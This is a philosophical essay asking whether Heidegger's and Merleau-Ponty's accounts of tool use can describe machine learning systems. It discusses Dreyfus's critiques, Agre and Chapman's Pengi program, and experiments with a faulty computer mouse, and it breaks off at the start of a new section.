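# Can phenomenological accounts of tool use describe machine learning systems?

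## What do phenomenologists say about using a tool?

Phenomenology is the philosophical study of how things show up in experience, from the first-person point of view. A phenomenologist writing about a hammer describes what it is like for the person using it, while they are using it, and leaves out its chemistry and the user's nerves and muscles. Two such descriptions have become standard. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) gave one in *Being and Time* (1927), and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty gave the other in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). In *Martin Heidegger*, Wrathall counts Merleau-Ponty's work among the many that Heidegger influenced, and the two accounts have much in common. But Merleau-Ponty started from perception and embodiment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty* explains, so his account of tools has a different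 basis.

Programmers, experimenters and philosophers have since tried to apply both accounts to computers, and more recently to machine learning systems. Whether the accounts fit depends on details that short summaries often leave out.

### Heidegger's workshop

Heidegger thought we perceive useful things as useful from the start. He rejected the familiar view that we first take in bare objects with a shape, a colour and a weight, and then judge some of them useful. Cerbone (2026), in *Heidegger on Being-in-the-World*, retells an example from a 1919 lecture course, in which Heidegger pointed to the lectern he was using. The students saw the place where the lecturer stands, and Heidegger saw his own place. Nobody in the room pieced the lectern together from brown patches and edges. A person can squint until only a patch of brown is left, but that takes effort, and it removes something from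 the experience without uncovering anything more basic.

In *Being and Time*, Heidegger calls things that we encounter through their use "equipment". His examples include pens, needles, shoes, clocks and even a whole room, which is equipment for living in. Strictly speaking, he says, there is no such thing as a single piece of equipment. Ink, pen, paper, blotting pad, table and lamp are what they are by belonging together. A hammer refers to nails, boards and a house in the non-linguistic sense that if nobody drove nails or fastened boards, there would be no hammers, only lumps of metal on sticks. Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher whose commentary *Being-in-the-World* (1991) shaped much of the English-language reading of Heidegger, concluded that a chimpanzee that reaches a banana with a stick is not using equipment. The stick is useful, but it has no place among other equipment.

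These relations form a chain. In Heidegger's example, a hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening something, fastening it is for protection against bad weather, and the protection is for the sake of sheltering people. The chain ends there because the last link is a way for someone to be, not another useful thing with a further use. Heidegger calls it the for-the-sake-of-which.

In *Some Terminology in Being and Time*, Blattner (2011) distinguishes a for-the-sake-of-which from a goal, even an ultimate one. A goal is a definite project that a person can complete, whereas a for-the-sake-of-which is something like being a student, a mother or the black sheep of the family. A carpenter can finish a house but never finishes being a carpenter, and keeps being one by taking the next job and doing it as carpenters do. This distinction matters for machines because engineers often give them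 goals, and on Heidegger's account a goal is not yet the end of the chain of purposes.

Heidegger calls the whole web of equipment, tasks and ways of living a world, by which he doesn't mean the planet or the sum of all objects. On Cerbone's reading, households and academic life are both worlds in this sense. Heidegger thinks the web comes before its parts, so the workshop as a whole is "earlier" than any single tool in it. Users also don't each make up the web in private. Cerbone can decide to give up coffee, but he learned what counts as a coffee cup by growing up among people who already used them and who would notice if somebody stirred paint in one.

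Heidegger uses the word Dasein, which in ordinary German means existence, for the kind of being that has a world. We are this kind of being. Our own existence is an issue for us, in that we can ask "Who am I?" and answer largely by how we live.

Heidegger uses "care" to name the structure by which things matter to Dasein. It is not a feeling, and a negligent carpenter has it as much as a devoted one. In outline, care means that a person is always already in some situation, ahead of it in the possibilities they are pursuing, and busy with the things at hand.

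### A hammer in use, too heavy, and on the scale

A carpenter nailing boards to a frame attends to the boards and the line of nails while the work goes well, and hardly notices the hammer. In Heidegger's terms, she encounters it as ready-to-hand. He claims that the less we stare at the hammer and the more we take hold of it and use it, the more we encounter it as what it is. Inspecting its outward appearance, however carefully, never reveals its readiness-to-hand. He also writes that equipment in use must "withdraw", meaning that attention goes to the work. The carpenter still doesn't act blindly, because her activity has its own kind of sight, which Heidegger calls circumspection. She sees that a board needs another nail, and shifts her grip without a thought.

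Dreyfus thought that a tool withdraws completely from the attention of someone absorbed in using it. *Skillful coping with and through technologies* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) quotes him as holding that an absorbed carpenter deals neither with a general property of the hammer, such as weight, nor with an aspect such as "too heavy". On his view, she applies no concept to the hammer at all. The philosopher John McDowell disagreed, arguing that concepts are at work even in unreflective action. In 1967 Dreyfus contrasted people with computers on this point: a computer had to recognise an object before it could manipulate it, while a person can handle an object in order to recognise it. If Dreyfus is right, a machine learning system that has to classify its tool before every use lacks something essential to skilled use, whereas if McDowell is right, the classifying alone would not rule out skilled use.

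When the carpenter turns to some thin trim, she notices that the hammer is too heavy for this job, and it becomes unready-to-hand. Heidegger says the remark that the hammer is heavy can still belong to the work, meaning that the tool takes force and will be hard to handle. The carpenter might grip it nearer the head or look for a lighter one.

Heidegger describes two other kinds of trouble besides a tool that doesn't suit the task. If the lighter hammer is missing from its hook, the carpenter can't use the trim and the nails, and they become more obtrusive the more urgently she needs the hammer. If a stack of timber blocks the wall, nothing is broken or missing, but she has to deal with the stack before she can do anything else. Trouble of this kind also brings the web to light, and Heidegger says that when this happens "the world announces itself". While the light hammer hung on its hook,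 the carpenter had no reason to think about what it was for or what it went with. Once it is gone, she sees both, along with the whole workshop in which she was already at home.

At the end of the day the carpenter puts the hammer on a scale and finds that it weighs 900 grams. (The scale is added here for illustration. Heidegger speaks of a thing with mass, subject to the law of gravity.) She now encounters the hammer as present-at-hand, an object with properties apart from any use. Its weight in grams doesn't make it too heavy or too light, because that judgment depends on a job. The hammer also loses its place. In the workshop it belonged on a particular hook near the bench, but for physics, Heidegger writes, it has only a position, no different in kind from any other. He attributes the change to the way she looks at the hammer, not to her having stopped hammering, since she could put it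 down and still see it as a tool.

Many summaries reduce these three modes to two. Coeckelbergh, for example, says that his computer becomes present-at-hand when its operating system crashes. Heidegger, however, says that a broken tool shows something of its bare presence but remains a thing to repair or shove out of the way, and so is "still not just a Thing which occurs somewhere". He describes equipment as seeming to be just present-at-hand only when he discusses what is left behind when something is missing. Anyone who looks for these modes in an experiment or a program has to keep them apart, because someone who curses a jammed computer mouse has noticed the mouse but is still trying to work with it.

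### Merleau-Ponty's cane and keyboard

Heidegger says very little about the carpenter's hands, arms and trained swing, whereas Merleau-Ponty starts with the body. His best-known example is a blind man with a cane. Someone who picks up a cane for the first time feels a stick pressing against the palm, while a practised user feels the kerb at the tip. In a passage that Coeckelbergh quotes, Dreyfus says that the blind man will notice the cane's length and surface if he runs his other hand along it, but that in use he notices neither these nor the pressure in his palm. The cane has become "a transparent access to objects". In Dreyfus's account, the man learned to use it this way without learning rules, by happening to touch something, doing it again and correcting himself.

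Merleau-Ponty makes a similar point about typing. A good typist may be unable to say which letter is to the left of the V, but she can still find it with her fingers. Merleau-Ponty calls this a knowledge in the hands, which is available only when she uses them. She doesn't consult a remembered chart of the keyboard, and her typing isn't a reflex either, since she can type a sentence she has never seen.

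Merleau-Ponty explains both cases by saying that habit takes the tool into the body schema, the sense of a person's body and its reach that guides movement without the person attending to it. A cane user doesn't add the length of the cane to the length of his arm, just as nobody measures the distance from shoulder to fingertip before picking up a glass. In his view, acquiring a skill rearranges the body schema, so that what a person can reach and feel now includes what the tool makes available.

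Psychologists distinguish the body schema from the body image, which *The Embodiment of Objects* (Schettler, Raja and Anderson, 2019) defines as a person's perceptions, beliefs and attitudes concerning their own body. A blind man may know that his cane is a piece of aluminium he bought last week, but that belief belongs to his body image and does not stop the cane from working as part of his reach.

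The scientific and philosophical meanings of "body schema" differ somewhat, though. In much of the research that Schettler and colleagues review, the body schema is a neural map that the brain updates from the senses. A rival school does without maps and treats the person and the tool as parts of one system, coupled closely enough to act together. Dreyfus's reading of Merleau-Ponty is closer to this second view, because it treats skill as the body's readiness to respond, with no stored picture of body or tool. A map of an arm and its gripper in a robot's control software would therefore fit one scientific use of the term, but it would not settle whether the robot has a body schema in Merleau-Ponty's sense. Laboratory tests have a similar limit, because they measure movements and responses, while Merleau-Ponty was describing an experience.

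### Purposes or the body

Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty both say that a skilled user stops noticing the tool, which is why later writers so readily combine them. Dreyfus moved freely between Heidegger's example of the hammer and Merleau-Ponty's of the cane. *On the Incorporation of Technological Tools* (Gutierrez, 2018), which treats the computer as the model of a modern tool, uses Merleau-Ponty's account of the body to complement Heidegger's. But the two philosophers explain the effect differently. Heidegger says the carpenter doesn't notice the hammer because he is absorbed in a task that belongs to a larger network of purposes. In Merleau-Ponty's account, the cane goes unnoticed because it has become part of the body its user perceives with.

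Outside the few standard examples, an object can fit Heidegger's account of tool use without fitting Merleau-Ponty's, and perhaps the reverse. Heidegger counts the roof over a railway platform as equipment that takes account of bad weather, and street lighting as equipment that takes account of the dark. Commuters rely on both without thinking about them, but they don't feel the rain at the edge of the roof as a blind man feels the kerb at the tip of his cane, and they never had to practise standing under it. The roof is equipment that never enters anyone's body schema. Dreyfus's chimpanzee may be an example of the reverse. On Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger, the chimpanzee has no equipment because it has no workshop, but with enough practice the stick might change what the animal treats as within reach. That might not be enough for Merleau-Ponty, but it is the kind of fact his account makes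 relevant.

I suspect that much of the disagreement over machines comes from people who have different halves of this pair in mind.

### Two questions about machines

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples, or from trial and error, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Most well-known ones are neural networks, which are very large arrangements of simple numerical units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training adjusts those weights little by little until the network's outputs improve. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by making one prediction after another. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. It acts on anything beyond the conversation through tool calls, which are structured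 requests that the model writes and surrounding software carries out, returning the results as text.

The split between purposes and the body affects which machine learning systems each account fits. Merleau-Ponty's account barely applies to a language model that works only through text, because the model has no limbs for a tool to extend, but the tasks that its tool calls serve are easy to list. The situation is nearly the reverse for a neural network that steers a robot arm. A gripper or a stick can lengthen the arm's reach, but the purposes are hard to find anywhere except in the people who set the robot to work.

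Discussions of AI and tools tend to confuse two questions. One is whether a machine can use tools in the phenomenologists' sense, as a carpenter uses a hammer. The other is whether a machine is a tool in that sense for someone else, as the hammer is for the carpenter. Suppose a programmer asks a language model to repair a faulty program. The model writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs a test, and the result comes back as text. Here the first question is whether the test is equipment for the model, and the second is whether the model is equipment for the programmer. The answer to the second could be yes even if the answer to the first is no.

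If the programmer works for an hour without thinking about the model, that is evidence about the programmer's attention, but not about how the test figures in the model's processing. A hammer can be ready-to-hand without having a point of view, because the carpenter has one. It is disputed whether anything in the carpenter's position must be a subject, meaning a being that has experiences and a first-person point of view. Heidegger remarks that hardness and resistance show themselves only to Dasein, "or at least something living".

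### Three strengths of claim

People who say that a machine "uses tools like a carpenter" may be making claims of very different strength. Suppose a language model sends a query to a search engine, gets an error message back, and rewrites the query.

The weakest claim is that the episode can be usefully compared to the carpenter's reaching for a lighter hammer. This analogy doesn't commit anyone to a view about what goes on inside the model. It is worth making if it helps an engineer notice something, for example that an error message should give the model details of what went wrong with the task, not just report that something did.

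A stronger claim, that of shared structure, is that the machine has the same organisation that the phenomenologist described in people. If so, the search engine should play one role in the model's processing while searches succeed and a different one when they fail, with the task guiding the change. Researchers can test this. A rewritten query would not be enough to confirm it, because a program with a fixed instruction to try again after an error would also send a second query.

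The strongest claim is that a machine learning model is literally a case of what Heidegger or Merleau-Ponty described. On Heidegger's account, the search engine a model uses would have to belong to a world, and the chain of purposes would have to end in a for-the-sake-of-which, a way of living that is the model's own and not only its user's. On Merleau-Ponty's account, the model would need a body whose reach the tool has changed. Sharing the structure they describe would not be enough on either account, unless that structure is all there is to having a world or a body schema.

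Saying that a language model literally uses tools requires claiming much more about the model than saying that it is literally a piece of equipment for the programmer. The latter describes the programmer's work and the model's place in it, so it requires no theory of what, if anything, the model experiences.

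## What happened when programmers built Heidegger's account into software?

The simplest way to tell a computer what a hammer is for is to add "function: hammering" to a record that already lists its weight (900 grams) and place (hook 3). Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, argues that this line misses what equipment is because it leaves out how hammers go with nails and boards, why anyone builds things, and the skill of swinging the tool. Heidegger had already warned that adding a value to a bare object only produces one more fact about the object, so the record still describes the hammer as present-at-hand.

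A programmer could reply that the missing relations are facts too, and store them. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expected a few million facts about objects and their functions to be enough for common sense. Dreyfus, who taught at MIT in the 1960s, thought storing the facts would be less difficult than getting the program to identify which ones mattered at any given moment.

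One version of this difficulty is the frame problem, which is how a program can determine which of its stored facts still hold after something in the world changes. Suppose a workshop robot has stored that the tin of nails is on the bench, the hammer is on its hook, the window is shut and the paint on the door is wet. If the robot pushes the bench across the room, the tin moves too, the hammer doesn't, and the window stays shut unless the bench hits it. A person sees this at a glance. The program could recheck every fact after every action, but that takes longer with each fact it stores. It could instead check only the facts that might have changed, but then it needs further knowledge to pick them out. Dreyfus also uses the name for the wider problem of deciding which facts are relevant. For example, the wet paint matters if the robot's next job is to carry the door, but not if it is to fetch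 nails.

Minsky tried to solve the problem of relevance with "frames", descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that each list the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party, which would require another frame, and so on without end. Many programmers of the period avoided the difficulty by working in "micro-worlds", artificial settings where only a few features could ever matter.

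In 1986 the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks tried getting rid of the stored facts. His robots repeatedly read their sensors instead, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". If someone moves the bench, the robot senses it in its new place and has no outdated record to correct. Brooks denied that he owed the idea to Heidegger. Dreyfus welcomed it as an important advance, but he compared the robots to ants because they responded to fixed features of their surroundings, whatever the situation. Brooks had also put off the question of how they might learn.

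### A penguin, some bees and no names

Two graduate students in the same laboratory, Philip Agre and David Chapman, wanted a program that would respond to things according to their role in what it was doing. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes the program they built, which plays a video game and seems to follow plans, though it has no explicit model of the game's world. Dreyfus traces this work to a talk he gave at the laboratory in March 1986 on why AI researchers should study *Being and Time*. The students' own accounts suggest that it developed more gradually. Chapman dates the idea that activity doesn't need plans to 1985 in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, his reply to a critic of Pengi and similar systems. Agre (1997) recalls that for a couple of years he filled notebooks with episodes from his daily life, such as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes.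 He turned to Heidegger for words to describe what he had noticed.

They were arguing against the assumption that orderly behaviour comes from carrying out a plan. In 1960 the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had proposed that a plan in the mind is essentially a computer program, and AI researchers took up the idea. In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre used Heidegger to explain why it appealed to them. Objects catch our attention when they are broken, missing or the wrong size, so the stories we tell about our days are mostly about problems. We overlook the routine in between, and come to think of life as a series of problems that call for planning. Agre thought that people mostly improvise, deciding again at each moment what to do, and that this works because their surroundings are familiar and rarely hostile.

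Agre and Chapman chose a game called Pengo, and the program that plays it is called Pengi. Agre admitted that the game was hostile, remarking in his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988), that "Your breakfast is not out to kill you." The player steers a cartoon penguin around a screen full of ice cubes and bees. The bees drift towards the penguin, changing direction at random every few seconds, and can kill it by stinging it. Either side can also kick an ice cube, which slides in a straight line and kills any bee or penguin it hits.

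A conventional program of the time would have given every object on the screen a name, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61, recorded where each one was, and used those records to simulate possible moves. Pengi instead keeps track of roles, which Agre writes as hyphenated phrases such as the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking, the-bee-I-am-attacking, and the-direction-I-am-headed-in. He calls this deictic representation, from a term linguists use for words like "this" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. Each role picks out something by its relation to the player and its use in what the player is doing. The phrases are labels for the reader and don't appear in Pengi as text.

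The difference is easiest to see in a single moment of play. Suppose the penguin, an ice cube and a bee are in one row, with the cube between the other two, and the bee is nearer to the cube than the penguin is. (The positions in the table are invented.)

| | Object records | Deictic representation |
|---|---|---|
| What the program keeps track of | PENGUIN in column 2, ICE-CUBE-61 in column 5, BEE-34 in column 7 | the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-ice-cube-next-to-me |
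| What matters about it | BEE-34 is two squares from ICE-CUBE-61 and PENGUIN is three squares from it | That bee is closer to the ice cube than I am |
| What follows | The program simulates several moves and chooses one | The penguin gets out of the way |
| The same position later, with a different bee | The program needs a general rule with a variable that can stand for either bee | Nothing changes |

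The last row shows what Agre hoped to gain. Pengi can apply what it does with one bee it is attacking to any other, because it doesn't distinguish between them. This let Agre and Chapman build the part that makes decisions entirely from logic gates and wires, with no stored plan and no memory of the previous moment. A separate visual system keeps a few markers on the things it is tracking, and can check, for example, whether two objects are in line or whether anything lies between them.

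Agre's best example is a trick with two ice cubes. A bee is in the open, with no cube in line with it. In this game, a sliding cube stops when it hits another. The visual system finds a cube that would stop against a second one if kicked. If the stopping place is in line with the bee, the penguin kicks the first cube there, walks round behind it, and kicks it again at the bee. Pengi makes the second kick because a cube, a bee and a clear path are now in the right arrangement, whereas a conventional program would make it because it had reached step two of its plan. Pengi would make the same kick if the cube had got there by accident. If another bee knocks the cube away before the second kick, Pengi has no plan to repair and responds to the new arrangement.

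Agre meant the idea to apply beyond the game. He wanted AI to represent statements like "The hammer I am using is too heavy", which make sense only within some activity, instead of timeless ones like "Snow is white". He also noticed that one object can fill two roles at once. Sitting outside a café, he put his coffee mug on his newspaper to keep it from blowing away. When he later picked up the mug to drink, the newspaper blew away. He was free to lift the mug as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from, but it had to stay in place to work as a paperweight. A record that listed the mug's function as "holds coffee" would have left out the second role until somebody thought to add it.

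In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, Agre calls the match with Heidegger a "rough analogy". Representing objects independently of anyone's purposes corresponds to the present-at-hand, and deictic representation corresponds to the ready-to-hand. By his own description, this is the weakest of the three kinds of claim. But because Pengi is a working program with a known design, we can also ask whether it has some of the structure Heidegger described.

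Pengi reproduces one part of Heidegger's account, in that ice cubes figure in its decisions only through what they are for at that moment. However, it has no counterpart to the unready-to-hand. A carpenter whose hammer is missing is still trying to do the job that needs it. When a bee knocks away the cube that Pengi was about to kick, the decision circuit has no record of what it was about to do, so it responds to the new board without registering that anything is missing. Pengi's chain of purposes also stops at winning the game, which is a goal and not a for-the-sake-of-which.

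### What Dreyfus credited and what he rejected

Twenty years later, Dreyfus wrote that Agre had in a way understood the ready-to-hand better than he had. At the time of his talk, Dreyfus had taken the ready-to-hand to be a class of things, namely equipment. He now thought that Heidegger, at his best, would deny that a hammer lying in a drawer is ready-to-hand. On this reading, the ready-to-hand is a "for-what" that draws a person into doing something. As evidence, Dreyfus cited a 1925 lecture course in which Heidegger says that we are first given the "for writing" and the "for going in and out", where we might have expected a desk and a door. Someone absorbed in leaving a room doesn't experience the door at all and is just going out. Pengi treats the things it responds to purely as functions, and Dreyfus thought this was right.

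Dreyfus still called Pengi a dead end. When an ice cube with a certain function comes close to the penguin, a rule determines the response, such as kicking it. Dreyfus saw no skill or learning in this. For a person, each experience changes what stands out the next time, and the person can respond flexibly because they are responding to the whole situation. Pengi's programmers had decided in advance everything that could be relevant in its world. So he thought Agre, like Brooks, had avoided the frame problem without solving it. He added that, happily, Agre had never claimed to be making progress towards building a human being.

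Agre concedes most of the facts behind this in his thesis. He and Chapman chose the roles and wrote the visual routines by hand, after studying how people play. He says Pengi could not form the new representations it would need if the bees changed their tactics substantially. He defends the design as the simplest machinery that can take part in this one activity, and doesn't offer it as a model of everything people do. That is a reasonable defence of Pengi as engineering, but he and Chapman still deserve the credit for finding out what matters in Pengo.

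Dreyfus's other complaint was that Agre hadn't tried to program the experience of being drawn to act. For Dreyfus, the ready-to-hand is a pull that a person feels, along with a sense of whether the response is making the situation better or worse. Agre had turned both the function and its relevance into items inside a machine. A version of Pengi that learned new tactics would answer the complaint about learning but not this one.

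Agre's own criticism, in his 1997 retrospect, was that Pengi views its world from above, as if from infinitely far away, and acts on it only through the penguin. Because it has no body or real location, anything on the screen might matter at any time, and it always has trouble dividing its attention among the bees. It can keep track of a particular bee only by following it across the screen, which Agre thought was uncomfortably close to giving the bee a name. He concluded that Pengi was not the clear alternative to conventional AI that he and Chapman had hoped for, though he didn't regard it as a failure.

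His diagnosis suggests that Heidegger's account of purposes and Merleau-Ponty's account of the body are harder to separate in a program than in theory. Agre had used the first without the second. Having a body settles much of what is relevant for a carpenter, because the things in front of her and within her reach are usually the ones she needs. Pengi lacked that help and had to pick out what was relevant with its visual markers.

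Other writers doubt that a better program would have helped. Beth Preston's 1993 paper "Heidegger and Artificial Intelligence" connected the ready-to-hand with a way of being directed towards things that doesn't involve representation. Masís (2014) mentions the paper in *Making AI Philosophical Again* as a forerunner of Agre's work. If Preston is right to connect the two, deictic representation looks like the wrong kind of thing to program, however well someone programs it. Agre thought this conclusion too pessimistic, and wanted to find out what kinds of representation people use in real activities.

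Masís goes further and argues that human existence is not a program that any hardware could run, because Dasein has to work out partly for itself who it is. He draws on Heidegger's distinction between the ontic, which concerns facts about particular things, and the ontological, which concerns what it is for anything to be the kind of thing it is. Programming, he argues, can only be ontic. He also cites a later lecture course in which Heidegger protests that he never meant to reduce human beings to creatures who can handle knives and forks or take the tram. In an abstract from December 2025, Masís calls the result a "fundamental impasse".

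The argument is strong against the claim that Pengi literally encounters ice cubes as ready-to-hand, but weaker against the claim that a program could share some of the structure of skilled use. Masís writes that if the ontological could be programmed it would not be ontological. This makes the impasse true by definition, so no program could count as evidence for or against it. Agre hadn't claimed much understanding for Pengi anyway. Masís quotes him as saying that "Pengi does not understand what it is doing", and that no computer had ever understood what it was doing to any significant degree.

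### Wheeler's representations and Freeman's rabbits

The philosopher Michael Wheeler was more hopeful. In *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), the book Dreyfus was reviewing when he gave his verdict on Pengi, Wheeler argued that a Heideggerian science of the mind was already emerging from research on robots and embodied skill. He gave a central role to what he called action-oriented representations, which carry little content, describe things from the agent's own position, and serve one action in one context. A robot heading for a doorway might represent "gap ahead on the left, wide enough for me" only until it got through, without building a map of the room. Pengi's roles are much the same kind of representation.

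Dreyfus replied that any system with representations has to determine which of them are relevant now, so it still faces the full frame problem. He pointed out that Wheeler's final chapter, which returns to the problem, asks readers to give some credence to Wheeler's "informed intuitions". Dreyfus also thought Wheeler was wrong about which kind of activity is more basic. Heidegger does describe people solving problems in the middle of a task, when equipment is unready-to-hand, and representations might well have a place there. But on Dreyfus's reading, all such problem solving depends on a more basic familiarity with the surroundings that involves no representations.

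The reply works best against a system that has to search a large store of representations. It is less convincing against one that forms a representation from what is in front of it and drops it a moment later, because that system has no store to search. We still need an explanation of why the robot registers the gap and not the pattern on the carpet. Wheeler didn't have one, but Dreyfus believed that the neuroscientist Walter Freeman might.

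Dreyfus describes a model that Freeman built from years of recording rabbits' brains as they sniffed. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds a carrot. Eating the carrot strengthens connections among neurons in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives smells, and the more the carrot satisfies the rabbit's need, the stronger they become. When the rabbit is next hungry and smells something similar, the whole bulb bursts into disordered activity and then settles into one of several stable patterns, called attractors, much as a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Freeman found that the pattern corresponded to what the smell meant to the rabbit, such as something to eat, and not to the smell's chemistry. Once the smell has started the bulb towards a pattern, the smell's own trace in the activity disappears. If things then go badly, for example because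 the carrot is out of reach, the brain can switch to another pattern and the rabbit tries something else.

Two features of this model appealed to Dreyfus. When the rabbit learns a new smell, all its other patterns shift a little, so it doesn't store the past as separate items that it would have to search. And because significance comes from the rabbit's hunger at the start, it doesn't have to be added to neutral facts later. He compared the rabbit to a teacher in a familiar classroom. When the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. She takes it for granted that writing on the board won't affect the windows, even if she writes "open windows". She doesn't have to check, because she responds only to changes that have mattered in the past.

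Freeman didn't claim to know in detail how the strengthened connections produce an attractor. In a footnote, Dreyfus added temporal-difference reinforcement learning, which he thought the model was missing. In this machine learning method, a system learns both to predict a reward and to make the movements that lead to it. Dreyfus ended by doubting the whole project, because what we find significant depends on our needs, our size and ways of moving, our pleasures and pains, and our culture. To find the same things significant, a program would need a detailed model of all that, and he thought there was no chance of anyone building one.

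### What learned networks change

Pengi's designers decided what would matter to it, whereas training determines much of this in a neural network. As early as 2002, Dreyfus said in a paper that such networks show how the past can affect perception and action "without the brain needing to store specific memories at all".

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, develop this thought using "sedimentation", Merleau-Ponty's term for the way experiences settle into habits, like particles settling in a liquid and losing their separate places. They compare this to training. A trained network doesn't store its examples as separate records, and every new input passes through all the weights at once. They see a parallel with the blind man's practised use of his cane.

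In computational phenomenology, a researcher describes a process from the first-person point of view, finds a network that performs a similar task, and compares the two, leaving aside what the brain may be doing. One comparison starts from an experiment by the psychologist Max Wertheimer, in which a person looks at a room through a mirror that tilts it by 45 degrees and, after a few minutes, suddenly sees it swing upright. Merleau-Ponty thought that familiar objects, especially faces, anchor this shift. RotNet, a network that identifies how far a picture has been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees), also relies heavily on faces.

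The comparison is suggestive, but the task itself could explain the similarity. Faces in photographs are nearly always upright, so any system that learned to detect rotation would probably come to use them. The two cases also differ in that Merleau-Ponty's observer comes to see a room where he could open the cupboard or sit down at the table, while RotNet produces one of four answers.

Beckmann and colleagues also emphasize opacity. They say that nobody has been able to break a network's workings down into operations on symbols, and that people's habits are likewise opaque to the people who have them. But these are different kinds of opacity. Researchers study a network from the outside and can't follow what it does. Merleau-Ponty's typist can't put her own skill into words. Better methods of analysis could make the network clear to researchers without helping the typist describe her skill.

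They hope to find structure common to lived experience and trained networks, but most of their evidence supports an analogy, which fits their frequent use of "resembles" and "analogous". They don't present the networks as literal cases of Merleau-Ponty's habits. They point out that a person's perception unfolds over time, as when she looks at the features of a face in a learned order, and that a network's sequence of operations is no substitute for this. Another difference is that, in their description, training ends before the network is used. The weights then stay fixed, while a carpenter's habits and the patterns in Freeman's rabbits keep changing with use.

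Even so, learned networks can now do several things that Dreyfus doubted could be engineered. His hardest case for a computer was betting on a horse race. The bettor usually needs to consider only such facts as the horse's age and past results, but other facts may be decisive, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent fight with the owner. Dreyfus wrote that because anything might be relevant to anything else, the human ability to recognise such facts seems magical. He quoted the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had said in 1983 that nobody had any idea how to get a computer to do it. Language models now recognise such facts routinely. Given a description of the race that mentions the allergy and the yellow flowers along the track, a current model will connect the two and advise against the bet, although no programmer wrote a rule about goldenrod. Models still make mistakes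 about relevance, as people do, but the frame problem no longer limits what computers can do in ordinary situations.

Dreyfus was also wrong to think that a program would need a detailed model of a human body and human motives before it could learn to act intelligently in our world. Language models learned largely from text. A defender of Dreyfus could answer that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models pick up our sense of what matters indirectly. That may be true, and it would explain a good deal, but the defender would then be conceding that this indirect sense is enough for a great many tasks.

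The success of networks doesn't vindicate the approach he attacked first. Minsky had expected common sense to come from millions of facts that people would write down, but it came from training instead. It is less clear whether networks represent the world. Many researchers say that they learn internal representations of it, while Beckmann and colleagues reply that a pattern of activity can be useful to an engineer without being a symbol for the network. The two sides agree about how well the networks perform, so performance can't settle the disagreement.

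Some of Dreyfus's points don't depend on the machines failing. A record with the line "function: hammering" would leave out the hammer's place among nails, boards and houses even if the program that used it never made a mistake. A program could also learn by itself to kick the right ice cube every time without feeling the pull that Dreyfus said Agre had left out, the experience of the cube as something to kick.

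His point about needs still holds too, in a narrower form. The smell of the carrot is significant to Freeman's rabbit because the rabbit is hungry. Training also gives a network a measure of better and worse, but engineers choose the measure. A network could therefore become excellent at picking out what is relevant to the engineers while nothing was relevant to the network itself. On Heidegger's account, relevance to the network would require care.

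## Can a tool's place in skilled action be detected without asking the user?

A carpenter can say afterwards that she hardly noticed the hammer, but researchers can't get such a report from a monkey, or from the many robots that produce only motor commands. If skilled use affects how the user moves, or how much attention is left for other things, researchers could look for those effects instead, including in a machine.

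Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, made the first attempt to detect a tool's place in skilled action without asking the user. When they searched a database of psychology papers in December 2009, they found no laboratory work on Heidegger. They thought this was understandable, since his philosophy isn't a psychological theory and can't be tested directly, but they believed it had testable consequences. If people stop noticing a tool that works and have to attend to it when it goes wrong, a sudden fault should change how they move and slow down anything else they are doing.

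### Herding with a faulty mouse

The participants played a game in which they used a computer mouse to steer a green dot, the pointer. A blue dot, the target, kept running away from it, and they had to keep the target near the middle of a pen, as a dog herds a sheep. Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, give the rule for the target's movement:

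t(n+1) = t(n) + a[t(n) − p(n+1)] + bη

Here t and p are the positions of the target and the pointer, and n is the frame number. The part in square brackets is the distance and direction from the pointer to the target, so the target moves directly away from the pointer, and faster the further away it is. The number a sets how strongly the target moves away, and b sets the strength of a random nudge, η, which stops players from holding the target still. The researchers modelled the game on balancing a pole on a fingertip, where a small tilt soon becomes a large one unless the finger moves.

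Players also had to count backwards by threes out loud. About thirty seconds into each one-minute trial, the mouse began to malfunction, and the pointer jumped around its correct position. It still roughly followed the mouse, because the researchers had adjusted the fault to make the game difficult but not impossible. After a few seconds the mouse worked normally again.

In the first experiment, six students each played six trials with a three-second fault while a motion-tracking system recorded the position of a marker on one finger. The second experiment measured the counting. Thirteen students each played one trial with a six-second fault. The researchers analysed nine of these students, excluding two who let the target escape and two who forgot to resume counting after the mouse returned to normal.

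The nine counted more slowly during the fault than before it, then returned to their earlier rate. Nie and colleagues describe the rate during the fault as close to zero. The behavior of the two who forgot to resume counting is consistent with this slowdown, so leaving them out probably didn't exaggerate the effect.

The slower counting shows that the fault took attention away from the numbers, but not that the attention went to the mouse. A faulty mouse also makes the game harder, and a faster target might have slowed the counting just as much with a working mouse. Dotov and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible, but think a shift of attention is the most plausible. *Measuring readiness to hand through differences in attention* uses a more direct method. Participants rotated an object with a tool while responding to visual signals, so that the researchers could compare attention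 to the task with attention to the tool.

### The pattern in a hand's movements

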